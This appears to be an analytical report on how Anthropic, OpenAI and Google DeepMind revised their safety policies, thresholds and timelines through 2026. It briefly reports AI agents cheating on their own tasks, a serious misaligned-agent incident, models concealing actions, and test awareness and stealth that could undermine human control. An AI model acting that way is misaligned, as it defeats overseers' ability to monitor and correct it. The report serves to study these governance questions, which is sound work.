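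In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident far more severe than any earlier publicly documented case of misaligned behaviour. Typical examples from six months before had involved one agent cheating on its own task. Cotra doubted that later warnings would be as clear, since more capable agents could conceal their actions better and companies could play problems down. This is one investigator's opinion, but it shows how lead time could shrink even if capabilities keep rising smoothly.

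Releasing a model to everyone would reveal more of its abilities, but it would also give those abilities to attackers. Labs therefore have the strongest reason to withhold the models they most need outside information about. Giving access to selected partners is a compromise, though 50 or so organizations using a model for defence will try far fewer things than millions of customers would.

### The case that the warning was good enough

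The labs can fairly say they foresaw the main dangers. Anthropic set a threshold for help with weapons before any of its models reached it, and OpenAI defined Critical cyber capability more than two and a half years before Astra. In June 2025, OpenAI also announced stronger safeguards as its models approached the High level in biology. All three main cases involved dangers that people had already imagined, and in each the lab added protections or restricted access before general release.

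This is a real achievement, and a sudden jump in general capability would have made it much harder. But a lab chooses when to release a model, so it can always have safeguards ready by then if it is willing to wait. The record on releases is therefore stronger evidence that labs were willing to wait than that they anticipated progress. It is also weak evidence about the period before release, when both the incidents at Anthropic and the breach at OpenAI occurred. OpenAI said it would extend its framework to cover training as well as deployment.

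Waiting also works less well when competitors are close behind. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public, but OpenAI released a model of similar general ability sixteen days later. A lab can give itself more time to prepare by pausing, but the rest of society has only until the first leading developer releases a comparable model.

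## Did the labs revise their safety plans?

If progress gave the labs less warning than they had planned for, they should have revised their plans. A lab can revise a plan by moving a date, changing the triggers and commitments that determine when it must act, or shifting staff and computing power to different research.

A lab can also rewrite its plan without learning anything about its timeline, for example because competitors have not made the same promises, governments have lost interest, or nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Only a revision that responds to measured progress shows that the lab checked its assumptions against the evidence. Labs may not give all their reasons, so it helps to compare the stated ones with the wording that changed.

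Most of the labs' revisions to their safety plans concerned triggers and commitments. Their timelines changed little. Anthropic's expected window for powerful AI moved back by most of a year, though the company did not present this as a correction. OpenAI kept its March 2028 goal, and Google DeepMind does not appear to have restated its view of 2030.

### Anthropic's tests became less exact

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, relied on progress being gradual. Anthropic planned to test models often enough, and set its warning threshold far enough below the dangerous level of capability, that no model could go from safe to dangerous between tests.

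Anthropic gave up most of that calculation in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to say exactly how large the safety buffer should be, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Staff would instead informally estimate the possible gains from further scaling and research. Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It stopped specifying its tests in advance and required staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold.

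These reasons all concern the difficulty of measurement, not the speed of progress, and the longer interval went against the trend. Six months was a little less than one doubling of METR's time horizon at the old seven-month rate, but about 1.7 doublings at the rate METR reported in November 2026. A separate trigger limited the effect by requiring an earlier test if effective compute rose fourfold, but the current policy has no such trigger. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it judges that a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly more risk.

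Anthropic then made two smaller changes in 2025. In March, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. In May, the month it first applied its ASL-3 protections, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to stop. It argued that the dangers in question came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, or from sabotage by AI systems, rather than from employees stealing a model.

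### The commitment to pause

Anthropic made the largest revision on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which would have required Anthropic to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed that language.

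The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. The old policy had also planned, for a later safety level, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. That is now only a recommendation for the industry.

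Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. It makes no promise to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor. That is probably the most likely case, given Amodei's statement in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

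In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either.
- US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and government action on AI safety had moved slowly.
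- One company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strongest level of security against state attackers "currently not possible".

Measured progress is part of the first reason. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether AI helped people with biological work, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Faster progress makes this problem worse. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the newest models at the end of a year-long trial would have time horizons about ten times as long as those of the models tested.

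The original policy also assumed that politics would keep pace with AI. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it might not be able to meet the later safety levels by itself, but it hoped that by the time models reached those levels, the world would see the dangers and governments would help. The assumption failed because politics moved more slowly than AI. Anthropic could therefore have needed to revise the policy even if it had correctly predicted when capabilities would arrive.

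### Does pausing alone reduce risk?

Anthropic's deeper argument was that risk depends on all developers together. Let a be the risk from its own models during a pause's length, and let Δb be the extra risk if less careful competitors take the lead in the meantime. A pause by Anthropic alone makes the world safer only if

a > Δb

Anthropic thought it likely enough that Δb would be larger, because if it stopped, careless developers would set the pace and it would lose influence over safety research and policy. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Nobody has measured either quantity, and a company that profits from continuing has an incentive to estimate Δb high.

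The inequality also leaves out how Anthropic affects its competitors when it doesn't pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defended a "race to the top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to others because job candidates, customers and journalists reward them. He conceded that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. If Mowshowitz is right, this influence on competitors should count against staying in the race.

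Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance research organization GovAI, changed their minds while studying the new policy. They write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they first reacted negatively, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought an actual pause would have shown credibly that the company considered the danger serious, while a published report that admits high risk and then justifies releasing the model anyway would not. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

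Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the old commitment allowed exceptions. A footnote in the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless developer. The 2024 version broadened this to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to drop the promise openly than to leave it in the policy and not follow it. They also thought the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so would require it to pause.

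In return for the weaker commitments, Anthropic promised more information. Its risk reports cover some models it uses only internally, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates. The goals aren't binding, and Anthropic grades itself on them. It met at least one early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, due by January 2027, was ready in October 2026. Outside experts have to review a risk report only if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out important information, though the trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review.

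The rewrite remained controversial. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in November a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organizers cited the February decision. This objection doesn't depend on whether the old promise was binding. The critics could reply that if Anthropic believes one company can't safely stop alone, it should put much more effort into making everyone stop. Williams and Freund had made a milder version of that point in the spring, when they found Anthropic's support for regulation weaker than its own argument required.

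### A threshold that was hard to define

Anthropic revised its trigger for automated AI research more often than any other trigger. The version in force until February 2026 had two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. The company would then have to make an affirmative case that it had made the resulting risks acceptably low. The higher level required progress to accelerate dramatically.

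Version 3.0 kept only the higher level. Two months later, one respondent in Anthropic's survey about Claude Mythos Preview thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic had therefore removed the lower level shortly before its models might have reached it, and the company no longer had to do anything specific if one did. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic removed the level for that reason.

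The company then reworked the definition in April and again in July. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress dramatically accelerates for reasons that probably involve automated research. For the second route, progress has to be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. Anthropic gave an example. If computation and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the rate of progress means

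(3 × 3)² = 81

times as much effective compute in a year. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

The July revision settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. If new ideas became so hard to find that progress without AI tools would fall to a third of its old pace, and those tools restored the old pace, AI would be tripling the speed of research. The threshold would still not be crossed, because overall progress would not have accelerated. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue. This fits the threshold's purpose of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement. But a lab in that position would depend heavily on AI for its research, and could face whatever risks that brings without crossing the threshold.

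Anthropic wrote that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". For example, METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to show whether progress has passed a threshold of 2. Anthropic still listed the July version as current in early December.

### Anthropic slows down

By autumn, Anthropic was citing faster progress as a reason for changing its plans. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that labs had to slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work could keep up. The first of his two reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since roughly that summer. PBS News reported that he believed an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

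In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay was meant mainly to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. Nolan reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if the security and alignment work had not gone well enough by January.

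Anthropic also moved staff, a clearer change in research priorities than any new document. It had transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

The waiting periods are short compared with the pace of progress. Amodei proposed that companies should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that leading models can complete would grow as follows during each delay:

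| Delay | Growth in task length at a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 9% |
| Six weeks (pretraining delay) | 30% |
| 60 days (Amodei's proposal, low end) | 46% |
| 90 days (Amodei's proposal, high end) | 77% |

Fourteen days is enough time for a quick review like the one Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and for some monitoring of real use, but not for most research into a problem the review finds. Amodei called the 14-day wait experimental and a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

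At the time of the February rewrite, Anthropic argued that it could not commit to stopping alone, yet nine months later it delayed one important activity alone. The two positions are compatible, because a company can choose to pause while refusing to promise a pause in advance. In April, Anthropic had added a note that it might pause even where the policy didn't require it. But the delay weakens the claim that competition makes pausing impractical, at least for six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the news, so investors did not seem to fear a large commercial loss, though other news could have contributed.

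Amodei wrote that Anthropic's theory of change was the same but that everything was now happening faster. He still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. His proposed legislation would instead require risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside the companies and limits on pace. The company's October roadmap had already added a policy framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

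The Associated Press reported in September that he had also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss safety. The request follows from the argument behind the February rewrite, since companies that can't safely slow down alone need a way to do so together. Sam Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks. That suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from competition.

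### What happened to the interpretability goal?

Anthropic's 2023 plan had made interpretability its big, risky bet. In April 2025, Amodei added a target date, aiming for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He said he wanted people to understand models before they became extremely powerful, which he thought might happen within a couple of years.

By July 2026, the scaling policy gave interpretability a more limited role. Anthropic promised alignment assessments that "meaningfully" incorporate it, alongside attempts to fool its own auditing methods. The policy sets no target for the share of problems interpretability should detect. Anthropic had already used the technique in this way on Mythos Preview, to look for signs that the model suspected it was being tested.

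Supporting an audit is a more modest aim than detecting most of a model's problems. But the first aim appears in a policy on catastrophic risk and the second in a research agenda, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic lowered its ambitions. Anthropic does not appear to have withdrawn the 2027 aim or given it a new date. The aim can reasonably be judged in 2027 if the company says how many problems a model has, which is the hard part of measuring whether it found most of them.

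### OpenAI: the team goes, the strategy stays

OpenAI's clearest change of research priorities came in May 2024, when it disbanded the Superalignment team, ten months after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had just resigned. Leike said that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply across its research.

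Neither explanation refers to new evidence about when superintelligence might arrive. OpenAI still expects AI systems to do much of the work of aligning their successors, but it no longer sets a date for a safety result. The dates that Altman and Jakub Pachocki announced in October 2025 are for capabilities, first an AI research intern and then an automated researcher. Such systems could help with alignment, but OpenAI could meet both goals without solving it.

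### A looser limit, then tighter practice

OpenAI revised the triggers in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards as models became more capable. This statement refers to progress, but not to any particular measurement or a changed timeline. The company also wanted to focus more sharply on specific risks and to have clearer rules for deciding when it had reduced them enough.

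OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI now deals with political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Fortune (2025) reported two changes to the limits on release:

| | Before April 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| "High" risk | No release | OpenAI may release the model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger |
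| "Critical" risk | No release | OpenAI may consider release if a competitor has already released a similar model |

The first change is smaller than it looks, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The second, which made one of OpenAI's safety limits depend on competitors' behaviour, matters more. Anthropic did the same more broadly ten months later. Both companies expected powerful AI soon, and both had concluded that a limit might do little good if only one company observed it. However, if each relies on the other's conduct to decide what is acceptable, a careless release by either can loosen the limits at both.

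The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version better organized and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the post said the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI does not appear to have published a later version of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Since then, the most important changes have been in OpenAI's practices. When it paused some training in August, it gave three reasons: the Hugging Face incident, early evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability, and rapid progress in its internal research.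 Together, these had made stronger safeguards more urgent at every stage of training, whereas the framework had mostly governed release.

This is the best example of OpenAI changing course because of measured capability. It did so only after a serious incident, and it was responding to tests of one model, not to a revised forecast of when powerful AI would arrive.

### A 2028 goal without a safe route to it

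In September 2026, OpenAI reported strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In the same post, it said it did not yet know how to get safely all the way to full recursive self-improvement, but it did not move the March 2028 date.

The goal and the admission don't strictly conflict. A supervised automated researcher is a step short of full self-improvement, and OpenAI hopes such a system would help solve the remaining problems. In a separate essay, Pachocki wrote that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to build defences. Kahn pointed out the circularity of proposing more powerful AI as the answer to the danger of powerful AI.

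Pachocki also gave the best argument for moving the date. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", and he expected progress to depend increasingly on how confident people were in their monitoring. If so, OpenAI may be able to build an automated researcher before it can do so safely. OpenAI could account for this by making the 2028 goal conditional on a stated monitoring standard. Pachocki hoped instead that labs would slow down voluntarily until the industry had shared standards, and that governments would then enforce them.

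### Google DeepMind adds earlier triggers

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice after publishing its research plan in April 2025. The framework centers on "critical capability levels", at which a model could increase the risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Google DeepMind lists four versions, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

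In version 3.0, the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could use to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed manipulation from its own framework five months earlier. Both companies had much the same public evidence about what models could do, so their opposite decisions probably reflect different views of which risks belong in such a framework rather than different measurements of progress.

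Version 3.0 also responded to the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that Google DeepMind already reviewed the case for a model's safety before release if the model had reached a critical level, and would now also do so before large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Such models could be misused, but they could also act in ways nobody had directed while helping to build their successors. The change closely fits the "acceleration" assumption in the company's research plan and came a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

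Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) added two "tracked capability levels", which trigger a smaller response when a model could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers stealth and awareness of being tested, which a model might use to undermine human control. The framework also raised the security standard for models with dangerous potential for misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded groups.

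These changes suit a lab that expects gradual progress. If capabilities rise smoothly, a model will pass a lower threshold some time before a higher one, and the lab can use the interval to prepare. Version 3.1 also includes a check on whether a new model differs materially from earlier ones. Rohin Shah has similarly argued that labs needn't repeat every dangerous-capability test on every model.

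The extra warning may be less useful than it sounds. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI researcher, noted that the two weapons thresholds differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework doesn't clearly distinguish, so a model could reach both at almost the same time. The stealth threshold is also vaguely defined, and the framework doesn't say who can block a release or when outside experts must take part. The researcher still considered the update an improvement.

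Google DeepMind gave general reasons for its revisions, citing discussions with outside experts, lessons from using earlier versions, changes in best practice, and a wish to spot less extreme risks sooner. It did not mention faster progress, competition or politics. Unlike the other two labs, it mostly added triggers and raised standards, though it had promised less to begin with.

### Have the five assumptions been updated?

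Google DeepMind based its research plan on five assumptions: that the current way of building AI would continue, that progress would not stop at human level, that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, though the date was uncertain, that AI might accelerate its own development, and that progress would be roughly continuous. The company does not appear to have restated or updated any of them since April 2025. The closest thing to a restatement is a December 2025 interview in which Shah defended the assumption of continuous progress, but he spoke only for himself. In June 2026, the company published a roadmap for securing AI agents.

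Two of the assumptions now need new wording, because AI at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults looks more than "plausible" by 2030 and acceleration has probably begun at one lab. The other three could stand largely as written, but an update would still be useful because the company has helped pay for a way to measure breaks in the trend and could say what result would make it change its plan.

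The omission may have done little practical harm, because the plan's "anytime" approach doesn't depend on a particular date. But a shorter timeline leaves less time for the research that Shah and colleagues had set aside as longer-term bets.

### Assumptions and revisions

| Assumption or aim | Evidence since | Revision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a fixed buffer between tests and danger gives enough warning | Broad progress stayed fairly smooth, but tests stopped ruling out danger | Dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 | Difficulty of measurement |
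| Anthropic: governments and other labs will act by the time the highest safeguards are needed | AI advanced quickly and governments slowly | Dropped the implied commitment to pause in February 2026 | Competition, politics, ambiguous thresholds |
| Anthropic: a clear threshold can mark automated AI research | METR estimated a doubling of progress, with a wide range | Removed the entry-level trigger; redefined the rest in April and July 2026 | Difficulty of definition |
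| Anthropic: safety work can keep up without a slowdown | Very fast progress from summer 2026 | Delayed pretraining, moved staff, began a 14-day wait | Fast progress; security and alignment not ready |
| Anthropic: interpretability detects most problems by 2027 | Still open | No new date found | None found |
| OpenAI: solve the core of superintelligence alignment by July 2027 | Unsolved | Disbanded the team in May 2024 | Integration with other research; Leike cited priorities and computing power |
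| OpenAI: no release of models with more than medium risk | Models reached High, then Critical | Loosened the limits in April 2025 | Clearer rules; more capable models need real-world safeguards |
| OpenAI: most safeguards can wait until release | Hugging Face incident; Astra's hacking ability | Extended monitoring to training in August 2026; no new framework found | The incident, test results and rapid internal progress |
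| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Heavy use of agents, but weaker monitoring | Kept the date | AI needed for defence and alignment |
| Google DeepMind: Exceptional AGI plausible by 2030 | Progress makes this look cautious | None found | – |
| Google DeepMind: AI may accelerate its own development | Probably under way at Anthropic | Extended safety reviews to large internal uses in September 2025 | Experience, expert advice and best practice |
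| Google DeepMind: progress is approximately continuous | No large break on broad public indexes | Assumption not restated; added earlier triggers in April 2026 | To spot less extreme risks sooner |
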